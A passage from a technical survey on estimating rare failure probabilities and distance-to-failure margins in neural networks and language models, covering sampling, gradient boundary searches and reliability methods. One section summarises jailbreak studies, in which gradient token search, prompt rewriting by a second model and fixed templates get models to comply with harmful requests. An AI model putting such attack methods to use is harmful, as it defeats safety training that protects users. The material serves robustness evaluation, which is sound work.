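A model writes its reply one token at a time, which creates natural points for splitting. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use these points to estimate how often replies to a fixed prompt fail:

1. Start N empty replies, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the original model extend every reply to the next checkpoint, for example by 20 tokens.
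3. Sort the partial replies into bins according to how likely they seem to fail eventually. The sorting can use a score or the model's internal representations.
4. Give each occupied bin about the same number of places, and fill them by drawing from the replies in that bin in proportion to their weights. Divide the bin's total weight equally among its new replies.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the replies are complete, then add up the weights of those that fail.

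Suppose 100 replies have weight 0.01 each, and at the first checkpoint 98 fall in an ordinary bin and two in a suspicious one. Each bin is then resampled to 50 replies that share its total weight equally, so the ordinary replies have weight 0.0196 each and the suspicious ones 0.0004. If five of the suspicious replies fail and none of the ordinary ones do, the estimated failure rate is 0.002. At that rate, plain sampling would need 500 replies on average to see one failure.

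Unlike ordinary splitting, this method keeps at least one reply in every occupied bin, so some low-scoring replies survive. It also needs no separate random moves, because copies of the same partial reply diverge as the model samples new tokens. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the bins are chosen. Poor bins make it less accurate, though, and a run can still miss a rare kind of failure altogether.

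The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the bins separate partial replies by their chance of eventually failing. If a bin mixes dangerous partial replies with harmless ones, the draw within that bin can easily drop the dangerous ones. The variance also depends on how much the chance of failure changes between checkpoints.

The method therefore works best when risk builds up gradually. If the first word determines whether a reply is harmful, and the model produces the dangerous word once in a million times, a sample of 1,000 replies will almost certainly contain none that start with it, so there will be nothing to copy. Angell and colleagues' proposals can help in that case because they make the dangerous word more likely. Weighted Ensemble should do better on long stories that gradually become toxic. Liu and colleagues, who tested toxic stories among other failures, report more efficient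 and reliable estimates than plain sampling on both small and large models.

A Weighted Ensemble run generates about as many tokens as N plain replies, and the judge scores only the N finished replies unless it is also used to score partial ones. Sorting the partial replies by the model's internal representations requires access to its weights. The same run also gives an unbiased estimate of the probability of another kind of failure, although bins designed for one failure may not help with another.

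#### Rewriting the ending of a reply

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use methods from statistical physics to approach rare replies gradually. These methods are closer to importance weighting than to splitting, but they also build a series of intermediate distributions. In place of fixed levels, they use

p_λ(y) = p(y)·exp(−λφ(y)) / Z(λ)

where p(y) is the model's probability of reply y, φ(y) is a measured property such as reading difficulty, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting λ to zero gives the original model, and more negative values favour replies with a higher φ.

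To sample from p_λ, the method cuts the current reply at a random position and generates a new ending. If the model itself writes the ending and the length stays the same, the new reply y′ is accepted with probability

min( 1, exp( −λ(φ(y′) − φ(y)) ) )

The model's token probabilities cancel out, so these moves need only a way to continue partial replies. Each move regenerates about half a reply on average, and a cut near the end changes little, so producing many nearly independent replies can take a lot of computation.

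The method runs such chains at several values of λ and uses importance weights to combine their samples. It must estimate the unknown constants Z(λ) at the same time. The method works only if neighbouring distributions overlap, for the same reason that splitting needs levels that are close together.

Dorman and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. They estimate how often it writes text that is very hard to read, and how often it writes replies with very high or very low probability. The model is small enough to generate millions of samples and check the results near the typical range. Neither estimate requires a harmfulness judge, but the results don't show how well the method would work for safety failures in a large model.

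Both this approach and Weighted Ensemble estimate how often the original model gives a certain kind of reply to a given prompt. If a service uses the same model, prompt and sampling settings, the same probability applies to its users. But the estimates cover only the prompts tested. Dorman and colleagues suggest combining detailed estimates for a few prompts with the extrapolation method of Jones and colleagues. This would still require a sample of prompts that resemble those users send.

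## Searching for the nearest boundary with gradients

Random changes almost never reach a nearby boundary, because few directions lead to it. Minimum-norm search uses gradients to find such a direction. It estimates the distance margin rather than the failure probability.

For the triage prompt, let g(δ) now be the logit of "urgent" minus the logit of "routine" with the change δ in place. This reverses the sign of the earlier score, so g is positive while the model answers correctly and zero at the boundary. The search tries to solve

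minimise ‖δ‖ subject to g(δ) ≤ 0

No formula gives the answer for a neural network, so solvers take repeated gradient steps and return the shortest failing change they come across.

### The first-order estimate

Close to the original prompt, g is approximately linear:

g(δ) ≈ g(0) + ∇g·δ

The gradient ∇g lists how fast g rises with each number in δ. To bring the right-hand side to zero, δ must satisfy ∇g·δ = −g(0). The size of ∇g·δ can't exceed ‖∇g‖·‖δ‖, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the length of δ must be at least

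d₁ = |g(0)| / ‖∇g‖

The change with exactly this length points straight down the gradient:

δ = −g(0)·∇g / ‖∇g‖²

If the model favours "urgent" by 3 logits and the gradient has length 12, the estimated distance is 0.25. (If the size of a change means its largest single coordinate, the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates.)

For a linear model, the estimate is exact. For a curved boundary, the step usually lands a little short or a little beyond. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, proposed repeating it:

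1. Compute g and ∇g at the current point.
2. Move by −g·∇g/‖∇g‖².
3. Stop if the model now fails. Otherwise, return to step 1.

If there are several possible wrong answers, the method described in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) computes the ratio |g|/‖∇g‖ for each and moves towards the one with the smallest ratio. Each wrong answer needs its own gradient, which is manageable for ten image classes, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would require limiting the search to a few likely tokens.

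*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls DeepFool a very effective heuristic that isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change. Each step takes the shortest route from the current point, not from the original prompt, so the steps can add up to a larger change than necessary.

The estimate also depends on the choice of score, and logits are a safer choice than probabilities. Suppose the logit gap is 10 and its gradient has length 20, which gives an estimated distance of 0.5. With only two possible answers, we could instead define g as the probability of "urgent" minus one half, which has the same boundary. But the softmax function is almost flat when the gap is 10, so the gradient's length is 0.0009 and the estimated distance is 551.

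### Penalties and bisection

Another approach replaces the constraint with a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c·max( g(δ), 0 )

The weight c sets the penalty for each logit by which the model is still correct. If c is too small, the best solution doesn't reach the boundary. For a flat boundary at distance 4, where g falls by 1 per unit of distance, c = 6 gives a change of length 3, which doesn't cause a failure, and any c of at least 8 reaches the boundary. In practice, a very large c makes the steps overshoot. The right value isn't known in advance, so the solver repeats the optimisation, raising c if the last run produced no failure and lowering it if it did.

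Bisection over the radius instead fixes a radius r and searches for the lowest g among changes no longer than r, pulling δ back whenever a step takes it outside. If the solver finds a failure, it tries a smaller radius, and if not, a larger one. The solver can miss a failure that exists within r, and one miss can make the search skip all smaller radii.

Several newer solvers adjust the radius during a single run instead. They shrink it after finding a point where the model fails, expand it otherwise, and keep the best change found so far. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) adapted a fixed-radius method to work this way and used the first-order estimate to set the initial radius.

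### When the gradient points the wrong way

Take a score with two inputs:

g = 4 − x₁ − x₂²

At the origin, g is 4 and the gradient is (−1, 0), so the estimated distance is 4. The step leads to (4, 0), where g is zero, and the search stops.

But the nearest boundary point is less than half as far away. On the boundary, x₂² equals 4 − x₁, so the squared distance from the origin is x₁² + 4 − x₁. This is smallest at x₁ = 0.5, where it equals 3.75, so the nearest boundary points are (0.5, 1.87) and (0.5, −1.87), both at a distance of √3.75, or about 1.94.

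The gradient misses them because x₂ appears only as x₂², which has zero slope at the origin. Continuing from (4, 0) with exact gradients wouldn't help, because the gradient there still points along x₁, even though every neighbouring boundary point is closer to the origin.

An error of this size matters a great deal if someone converts the distance into a probability. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, the flat-boundary relation gives a failure probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ for a distance of 4, but the true probability in this example is about one in 9,000.

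A random restart begins the search from another point. Starting from (0, 1), g is 3 and the gradient is (−1, −2), so the step leads to (0.6, 2.2). The model fails there, at a distance of 2.28 from the origin. Bisection along the line back to the origin finds a boundary point at a distance of 1.937, which is almost exactly the minimum.

The result depends on the starting point, though. From (0, 0.1), the same two stages give a distance of 3.49. If each restart has a one in ten chance of ending near the closest boundary point, 29 restarts have a 95% chance of finding it, but in a real model nobody knows the chance for each restart. The shortest change from all the runs is still an upper bound on the distance margin.

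### Comparing solvers on a fixed budget

A weak solver makes a model look robust, so it helps to know how well solvers do when they all have the same budget. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 methods on image classifiers, allowing each 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. (They report 815 experiments, although the numbers they list for the two image datasets add up to 650.)

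They score each solver by its optimality, which compares its distances with the shortest that any solver found for the same image. If the model classifies all the unchanged images correctly, the score is

optimality = (ε₀ − average distance found) / (ε₀ − average shortest distance)

where ε₀ is the largest of the shortest distances, and anything beyond ε₀ counts as ε₀. Suppose there are two images, and the shortest known failing changes have lengths 1 and 3. A solver that finds 1.5 and 3 scores (3 − 2.25)/(3 − 2), or 75%. If every solver misses a closer failure, the best of them can still score 100%.

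Results for Euclidean distance on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, show how much solvers differ:

| Solver | Optimality | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, adjusts the radius at each step | 92.9% | 998 | 998 |
| APGD, fixed radius with a search over radii | 92.9% | 775 | 755 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox library | 40.6% | 256 | 255 |
| DeepFool, ART library | 32.3% | 269 | 1,341 |

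DeepFool stops at the first failure. The Foolbox version used only about a quarter of the budget and ran in roughly a thirteenth of DDN's time. DeepFool is a reasonable way to get a first bound quickly, but it gives a poor final measurement.

Implementations of the same method can differ even more. On CIFAR-10, with distance measured as the sum of absolute changes, the original APGD scored 90.9% and the ART version 25.6%. The ART version makes five random starts by default instead of one, and these used up the budget before the search could reach smaller radii. Restarts help only if the budget is large enough. On ImageNet, two versions of APGD that optimise different scores reached 95.9% and 36.2%. A published distance should come with the names of the method and library, and the library's settings.

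#### Combining solvers

None of the solvers reached 100%, so different solvers were best on different images. Scionis and colleagues build on this result by dividing a budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes among several solvers and keeping the shortest change for each image. Their algorithm repeatedly adds whichever run raises the average optimality most per extra pass. They chose the combinations on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each model.

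For Euclidean distance, average optimality on the 13 new models rose from 98.83% with 4,000 passes to 99.56% with 12,000. Of the 12,000 passes, 3,300 went to ordinary first runs, 4,000 to random restarts, and 4,700 to runs aimed at a particular wrong answer. After a solver's first run, using the remaining passes to try other routes to the boundary usually worked better than taking more steps on the same route.

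The study also compared these combinations with AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks that tests one fixed radius. For one ImageNet model, AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified at a Euclidean radius of 3.0, while the largest combination left 15.5%. AutoAttack had therefore missed failures on nearly a quarter of the images it counted as robust. But when distance was measured as the largest change to any colour value, the largest combination did at least as well as AutoAttack at the standard radius on only five of the 13 models.

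Testing models at a single radius can also give a misleading ranking. When Scionis and colleagues varied AutoAttack's Euclidean radius on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 models moved at least five places in the ranking. Measuring each input's distance to the nearest boundary avoids having to choose a radius.

They suggest rejecting a new model early if its distances after 4,000 passes are already shorter than an older model's after 12,000. More passes can only shorten the new model's distances, so they can't improve its result on that test. But the older model's distances are upper bounds too, and a better solver could shorten them enough to reverse the order.

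By the compute formulas in the section on costs, 12,000 passes, half forward and half backward, take about as much compute as 18,000 forward passes. For an 8-billion-parameter language model and a 100-token prompt, that is about 29,000 TFLOPs. This equals about 800 chat trials, far fewer than the 100 million needed to measure a probability of one in a million by plain sampling. However, both benchmarks cover only image classifiers, so they don't show how many passes a language model would need.

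### Embeddings and activations

A language model's embeddings and activations are continuous, so these solvers work on them directly. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, which together use about as much compute as three forward passes. If the change enters at a middle layer, each step reruns only the layers after it.

The embedding that a gradient search finds may not correspond to any text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distances between all 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using the largest difference in any coordinate as the distance. The two closest tokens are 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. If each embedding in a prompt moves by less than 0.015, it stays closer to its own token than to any other, so rounding to the nearest tokens gives back the original prompt.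 The study uses changes of 0.001, a thirtieth of the smallest distance between tokens.

A distance margin of 0.001 in this space would matter mainly if someone could change the embeddings directly. It would be a real property of the network, but it wouldn't mean that a user could cause the failure by typing.

Embedding distance is also a poor guide to meaning. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) searched 500 film reviews for the token replacements that shift the embeddings least, and these mostly involved punctuation marks and numbers. In the triage prompt, replacing one number with another could turn a normal blood pressure into a dangerous one, and a different answer would then be correct, not a failure.

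#### Plateaus

The first-order estimate may be especially unreliable for activations. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) found that small changes to activations have little effect on a model, which suggests that activations sit on plateaus. The models were less robust along directions that seemed to represent a single feature than along mixtures of two such directions.

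On a plateau, the gradient is small and the estimated distance is too large. Suppose the logit gap is 3, and it falls by 0.1 per unit of distance for the first unit and by 5 per unit after that. The first-order estimate of the distance is 30, but the boundary is at 1.58. In this simple case, the step overshoots and bisection along the same line corrects it. If the gradient on the plateau also points in the wrong direction, the search needs restarts, and feature directions would be natural starting points.

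In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied the shape of these regions in several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They rotated an activation away from its original direction and measured how strongly the following layers stretched or compressed the path. Stretching was low around natural activations and peaked at about 90° on either side.

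The output may change after a much smaller move than a 90° turn, which moves an activation by 1.4 times its own length. The peaks show where the layers stretch the space most, not where the output changes, and the directions were random, so they may have missed a much shorter route to a different output.

Finlayson and colleagues moved activations in Llama along one chosen direction, from English to Chinese. The most likely next token switched from English to Chinese when the activation passed from one region to the next. The distance to the switch is an upper bound on the shortest distance to that change in output. The paper doesn't report a shortest distance, so it gives no distance margin.

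#### Very close to the boundary

At very small scales, the boundary may not be smooth. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) examined a language model at a point where its two highest logits were almost equal. On every two-dimensional plane tested, the regions where each token had the highest logit were highly fragmented, with many boundary crossings close together.

When a line crosses the boundary several times, bisection finds one of the crossings, but not necessarily the first. The last few digits of a measured distance may therefore mean little. The test point was deliberately placed near a tie, so the result doesn't show that boundaries are equally fragmented at larger scales.

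### Searching over tokens

For text, a gradient can suggest replacements but can't make a small move towards them. If a token with embedding e is replaced by one with embedding e′, the first-order estimate of the change in g is

∇g·(e′ − e)

where ∇g is the gradient at that position. One backward pass gives the gradients at every position, and multiplying them by the table of embeddings gives an estimate for each of the roughly 5 million single-token replacements in a 100-token prompt. MHIS uses gradients in a similar way to propose its moves.

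The estimates are rough because a replacement moves the input a long way. In the two-input example, moving from the origin to (0, 2.5) has an estimated effect of zero, yet g falls from 4 to −2.25 and the model fails. The ranking would put this replacement no higher than one that has no effect. The search therefore has to run the model on the promising candidates to see which ones make it fail.

Greedy coordinate gradient, the search that Ehghaghi and colleagues used, tries 128 candidates at each step. Each candidate takes one forward pass, and computing the gradient counts as three more, so a step takes the equivalent of 131 forward passes. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 100 tokens, that is about 210 TFLOPs, compared with 5 for a step in embedding space.

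This search may replace any of the tokens in an added passage and doesn't look for the smallest change, so the result is a compute margin. To estimate a distance margin in tokens, one would limit the search to one replacement, then two, and so on until it finds a failure. The limit at which it first finds one is an upper bound on the distance margin.

When replies are open-ended, no single logit gap separates acceptable replies from failing ones. According to *Decision Potential Surface*, finding the boundary directly could require comparing every pair of possible replies. For 250-token replies and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁴⁹ pairs.

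Gradient searches avoid this by using a stand-in score. In their experiments, Ehghaghi and colleagues use the probability that the reply begins with a specified phrase, and a judge then decides whether the full reply is a failure. Because a harmless reply can begin with that phrase and a harmful one can begin differently, the search can stall even when failures are close by.

### Searching without gradients

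Computing gradients requires the model's weights, while bisection along a line needs only its outputs. *Noiser* (2025) adds noise to the embedding of one token and uses bisection to find the largest amount that leaves the model's prediction unchanged. It does this to identify which tokens matter most to the prediction, but each result is also a distance to the boundary in one direction. At ten model calls per token, a 100-token prompt takes 1,000 calls.

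Such a distance can be far above the minimum, since the direction is random. A search that sees only whether the model fails can improve the direction in four stages:

1. Find a boundary point by bisection.
2. Make m small random moves from it, and record which ones cause a failure.
3. Add up the moves that cause a failure and subtract the others. The result points roughly towards the failing side.
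4. Use this direction to choose a closer point, and return to the boundary by bisection.

If the boundary is flat, the cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the correct one is about

1 / √( 1 + πn/(2m) )

where n is the number of dimensions. A cosine of 1 would mean that the direction is exactly right. With n = 4,096, 100 moves give a cosine of only 0.12, and 4,096 moves give 0.62. Ten rounds with 4,096 moves each would take about 41,000 calls. A backward pass gives the exact direction for about as much compute as two forward passes.

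Even this isn't possible with most hosted language models, because they accept text and not embeddings. One can instead start from a failing version of the prompt and undo its edits one at a time, keeping each undo that leaves the prompt failing. If the failing version has 16 changed tokens, one pass takes 16 tests. The number of remaining edits is an upper bound on the distance margin in tokens.

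At temperatures above 0, each test needs repeated replies. Suppose a prompt counts as failing if more than half of its replies fail. Distinguishing a failure rate of 60% from one of 50% takes about 100 replies, so the 16 tests could take 1,600 calls, most of them on prompts close to the boundary.

Finding any failure takes far fewer calls than finding the nearest one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues had a second model rewrite prompts using only the replies and the judge's verdicts, ten attempts were enough to break 97% of prompts for Qwen2.5-7B. They ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, but the method would work the same way on a hosted model. It gives a compute margin but almost no information about the distance to the nearest failure.

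### Compute margins in practice

Ehghaghi and colleagues used ten models to compare the gradient-based token search, rewriting by a second model, and fixed templates. They used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 from a similar benchmark, allowed at most ten attempts per request, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

The study's main measure, compute to 50% risk, is the average computation per prompt at the smallest attempt limit that breaks at least half of the prompts. Suppose each attempt takes 10 TFLOPs and, of four prompts, one breaks on the first attempt, one breaks on the fourth, and two do not break. The smallest limit that breaks half of them is four attempts, and the average is (10 + 40 + 40 + 40)/4, or 32.5 TFLOPs. The measure is an average over easy and hard prompts, not the compute needed to break a typical one. The study checked limits of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8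 and 10 attempts, so the values are somewhat coarse.

The results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 on HarmBench were:

| Parameters | Gradient search (TFLOPs) | Rewriting (TFLOPs) | Templates (TFLOPs) | Broken in ten attempts: gradient search | Broken in ten attempts: templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 | 81% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 | 73% | 94% |

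Under gradient search, the compute margin was twenty times as large for the largest model as for the smallest, compared with less than three times as large under templates. Most of the twentyfold increase comes from the compute needed for each step, which is roughly 15 times as much for the largest model because it is about 15 times the size. The number of steps rose by only about a third. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are more resistant to gradient search, and the drop from 99% to 73% of prompts broken is better evidence for this than the increase in compute margin.

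The template figures are harder to interpret. The totals are too low to include the judge's compute, but the 8.2 TFLOPs reported for the smallest model is well above what its ten replies need, which is about 3 TFLOPs at most. If the totals include a fixed amount of compute for each attempt, the attacker's own compute rose more steeply with model size than the table suggests.

More training didn't always raise the margin. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3 at four stages of training. Templates needed 9 TFLOPs for the base model and 52 after the first stage of fine-tuning, when the model learned from example replies. The figure fell to 41 after training on preferences between replies, and to 26 after reinforcement learning, the final stage.

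Whether a safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B appears more robust than the original depends on the search method. Its margin was higher under rewriting (45 TFLOPs, compared with 31 for the original) and slightly higher under templates (25 compared with 21). But gradient search succeeded on half of the prompts for the safety-trained model with 189 TFLOPs, and never succeeded on half for the original. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training used natural-language prompts, while gradient search produces token sequences unlike any in that training.

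The margin also depends on the type of request. For the safety-trained model under templates, it was about five times higher for harassment than for cybercrime, so an average over all requests hides which types are easiest to get the model to comply with.

None of the three searches was adapted to a particular defence, and Ehghaghi and colleagues expect that adapting them would lower the margins. They cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive searches broke 12 published defences with success rates above 90%. The original evaluations of those defences had reported rates near zero.

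## Sampling around a boundary point

Gradient search finds a boundary point and its distance, and structural engineers have long turned such distances into failure probabilities. Their simplest technique, the first-order reliability method (FORM), has three steps:

1. Rewrite the random quantities as independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For example, the formula ε(2Φ(x) − 1) turns a standard Gaussian variable x into uniform noise between −ε and ε.
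2. Find the failing point nearest to the origin. Gaussian density falls with distance, so this is also the most probable failing point.
3. Apply the flat-boundary relation to its distance.

If a search puts the triage prompt's boundary at 4.75s, FORM gives a failure probability of one in a million without any random trials. The estimate is exact if the boundary is flat, but about eight times too high if the boundary has the slight outward bend described in the first section. The second-order correction needs the curvature in all 4,095 sideways directions. Sampling near the boundary can correct the error without measuring any curvature.

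### Moving the noise to the boundary

Recentred importance weighting keeps the Gaussian noise and its standard deviation s but moves its centre from the original input to the boundary point a. The importance weight of a sample δ is then

w(δ) = exp( −a·δ/s² + d²/(2s²) )

where d is the length of a. Only movement along a affects the weight, so the noise in the other 4,095 directions doesn't make the weights uneven.

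If the boundary is flat, half of the samples fail. With d = 4.75s, a sample exactly on the boundary has a weight of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and samples deeper in the failing region have smaller weights. The average over all samples, counting those that don't fail as zero, is 10⁻⁶.

With d in units of s, the relative variance of one sample is

exp(d²)·Φ(−2d) / Φ(−d)² − 1

At d = 4.75 this is about 5.4. Dividing it by the square of the desired relative error gives the number of samples needed, so a 10% error requires about 540 samples.

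| Distance to a flat boundary | Failure probability | Recentred samples for 10% error | Plain samples for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 340 | 74,000 |
| 4.75s | 10⁻⁶ | 540 | 100 million |
| 6s | 10⁻⁹ | 690 | 100 billion |
| 7s | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 810 | 78 trillion |

Most of the computation now goes into finding the boundary point, which takes the equivalent of 18,000 forward passes with the largest search budget from the last section.

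The same procedure works when the boundary curves gently. If the boundary bends away with a radius of curvature a thousand times its distance, about a third of the recentred samples fail instead of half. Their weighted average gives the correct probability, and reducing the error to 10% takes about 700 samples.

An inaccurate centre is a bigger problem. Suppose the boundary is flat at 4.75s, but the search stops at a boundary point that is 10% farther away than the nearest one and 2.2s to the side of it. FORM's estimate is then about 12 times too low. Recentred weighting is still unbiased, but the sideways shift makes the weights much more uneven, so reaching a 10% error takes about 73,000 samples. That is about 135 times as many as with the exact centre, but far fewer than the 100 million that plain sampling takes.

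### Failures in several directions

The two-input example in the last section has two nearest boundary points, at (0.5, 1.87) and (0.5, −1.87). Sampling around one of them would usually find only about half of the failure probability. With s = 0.5, a thousand samples around (4, 0), where the first-order search stopped, would usually give an estimate more than 10,000 times too low.

Suppose a model has ten flat boundaries, each at 4.75s and all in perpendicular directions. The failure probability is ten in a million. If the noise is centred on one of the boundary points, 540 samples have only about a 0.25% chance of including a failure that belongs solely to the other nine regions. The estimate will almost certainly be about one in a million, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in a million. This is a tenth of the true probability, and nothing in the sample reveals the error.

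The estimator is unbiased only because of rare runs that land in another region and have an enormous weight. By the relative-error formula, getting the error down to 10% would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ samples, compared with 10 million for plain sampling.

The solution is to use all ten centres, choosing one at random for each sample and drawing the noise around it. The weight is the original density divided by the average of the ten recentred densities. A 10% error still takes about 540 samples in total, or 54 around each centre, so extra centres add little to the sampling, and the hard part is finding them.

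### Dominating points

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, use the theory of dominating points to decide which centres are necessary. For each candidate centre a, draw the flat surface through a at right angles to the line from the original input. The candidates are dominating points if they meet three conditions:

- Every failing point lies on or beyond at least one of these surfaces.
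- Each candidate is the nearest failing point among those on or beyond its own surface.
- Removing any candidate would leave some failing points uncovered.

The first condition limits the weights. For a failing point beyond the surface through a, the original density is at most exp(−d²/(2s²)) times the density centred on a, where d is the distance from the original centre to a. With k centres in equal shares, the point's weight is at most k exp(−d²/(2s²)). This rules out failures with weights near 1, which occur in the example with ten directions.

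If the failing region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, one dominating point is enough. Otherwise, Bai and colleagues find the points one at a time:

1. Find the nearest failing point.
2. Exclude everything on or beyond the surface through it.
3. Find the nearest failing point in what remains, and repeat until no failing points are left.

For a ReLU network, each search is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. These show whether each unit is off or on. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of units, as it does in exact verification.

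The number of dominating points can also be very large. A ReLU network's boundary consists of many flat pieces, and wherever it wraps around the original input, the dominating points already found leave some failing points uncovered. In hundreds of dimensions, this can happen in very many directions. In the extreme case, everything beyond a fixed radius fails, so every point on the sphere is a dominating point and no finite set covers all the failing points.

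### How much the missing centres matter

In *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021), largely the same researchers argue that an estimate can often do without most of these points. In one version of an example with a single Gaussian variable, failure occurs at 3s on one side and at 6s on the other, and the noise is centred on the nearer boundary. The relative-error formula gives a required sample size of about 600 million, compared with 340 without the far region. But the chance that a sample reaches the far region is about 10⁻¹⁹, so no real run would include one. Leaving the region out makes no practical difference, because it holds less than a millionth of the failure probability.

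They tested the idea on a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 inputs and two ReLU layers of 20 units each. Finding the first 100 dominating points took a week, and many more probably remained. They then estimated the chance that Gaussian noise changes the label of one image, using between 1 and 41 centres and 100,000 weighted samples. The number of centres made no noticeable difference. The estimates also agreed with those from 10 million plain samples at the noise levels where plain sampling found enough failures.

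Extra centres made the estimates slightly less precise because they diverted samples to unimportant regions. In a separate test on a random walk with ten known dominating points, 10,000 samples gave estimates of 9.15 × 10⁻⁸ with one centre and 9.23 × 10⁻⁸ with all ten, but the interval was about twice as wide with ten.

These results are consistent with the example with ten directions, in which the missed regions are as important as the one sampled. Bai and colleagues prove that, in the limit as failures become rarer, the most significant dominating point is enough if no other point is equally significant. At a fixed noise level, many slightly more distant regions can still together contribute much of the failure probability. A flat boundary at 5.5s has about a fiftieth of the failure probability of one at 4.75s, but a thousand such boundaries in different directions would together have about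 19 times as much.

That evidently didn't happen with the digit classifier, at least at the noise levels that plain sampling could check, possibly because many of its dominating points lie in similar directions, so noise centred on one also reaches its neighbours' failing regions. But the classifier has only 40 hidden units, so this result is weak evidence about larger networks. Bai and colleagues warn that their approach can underestimate the risk, and they recommend it mainly where finding every dominating point is infeasible.

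### Larger networks

In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) use gradient-based attacks instead of an exhaustive search to guide the importance sampling. They compare the method with FORM, its second-order version and cross-entropy importance sampling, and report accurate estimates for a variety of models on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that the method relies on the attack's effectiveness and can't handle very high-dimensional data such as ImageNet.

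Thales' software package *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024) offers both FORM and importance sampling for neural networks. Both methods first search for the most probable failure point, which can be done with attacks from the Foolbox library. The choice of attack matters, since Foolbox's version of DeepFool did poorly in the solver comparison.

An earlier method copes with larger inputs. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, use gradients to guide something closer to splitting, which doesn't need a boundary point to start from. Let v be the number of logits by which a sample falls short of failing, or zero if it fails. The method draws particles from the original noise and gradually raises a penalty β from zero:

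1. Choose the next β so that the particles' weights stay fairly even. An effective sample size of 80% to 95% of the particles worked well.
2. Record the average of exp(−(increase in β)·v) over the particles.
3. Discard particles with a large v more often than the others, and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move the particles, using gradients to propose moves towards failure and an acceptance test to preserve the correct distribution.
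5. Repeat until enough particles fail. Multiply the recorded averages together, and multiply the result by the share of particles that fail.

In one test on a digit classifier with two layers of 200 units, uniform noise had about a 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ chance of changing the predicted label of one image. The splitting method of Webb and colleagues needed at least 500 moves per level to avoid estimates that were far too low, while the gradient version needed about ten. The reference value came from a much longer run of the gradient version, but splitting also converged to it with enough moves.

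Gradients help most when failures are extremely rare. On a linear model with a known failure probability, their advantage was clear when that probability was 10⁻¹². At 10⁻⁶, the advantage was small and disappeared with enough model calls. These comparisons count each gradient as two model calls.

Tit and colleagues also tested two ImageNet classifiers, on one image each. The failure probability was about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for MobileNetV2 (3.4 million parameters) and 10⁻⁸ for ResNet18 (11 million). The runs used tens to hundreds of thousands of calls. For ResNet18, plain sampling would need about 90 million calls on average to produce one failure, and the splitting method returned an estimate of zero even with many particles and moves.

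### Estimates from a formula

If the boundary is nearly flat, it may not be necessary to search for it at all. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, apply the flat-boundary relation to the first-order distance estimate. With g as the logit gap and only one possible wrong answer, this gives

P ≈ Φ( −g / (s·‖∇g‖) )

When there are several wrong answers, adding up their probabilities would count some noise vectors more than once, because one vector can cross several boundaries. Han and colleagues avoid this by using a multivariate normal distribution whose correlations come from the angles between the boundaries.

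The second estimator replaces g and its gradient with averages over a few noisy copies of the input, so that the linear approximation is more accurate across the whole range of the noise. Five copies were enough for the estimate to stabilize.

They timed both estimators on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. For 50 images, plain sampling with 10,000 samples per image took about 20 minutes on a graphics processor. The first formula took 2 seconds and the averaged version took 6 seconds. Those times imply speed-ups of about 600 and 200, but the paper's text gives 35 and 17.

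The averaged version was the more accurate of the two. Both became less accurate as the noise grew, but the averaged version stayed accurate at higher noise levels on models trained to have small gradients. The model's softmax confidence was a worse estimator, which is unsurprising because it doesn't depend on the noise level.

These tests don't show whether the formulas work for rare failures, because 10,000 samples can't measure probabilities much below 10⁻⁴. The first formula fails badly on the two-input example, as the last section showed, and the averaged version is hardly better. With s = 0.5, the averaged version gives 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, while the true probability is about one in 9,000. Averaging over noise lowers the gap from 4 to 3.75, but the gradient still points in the wrong direction.

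### Obstacles for language models

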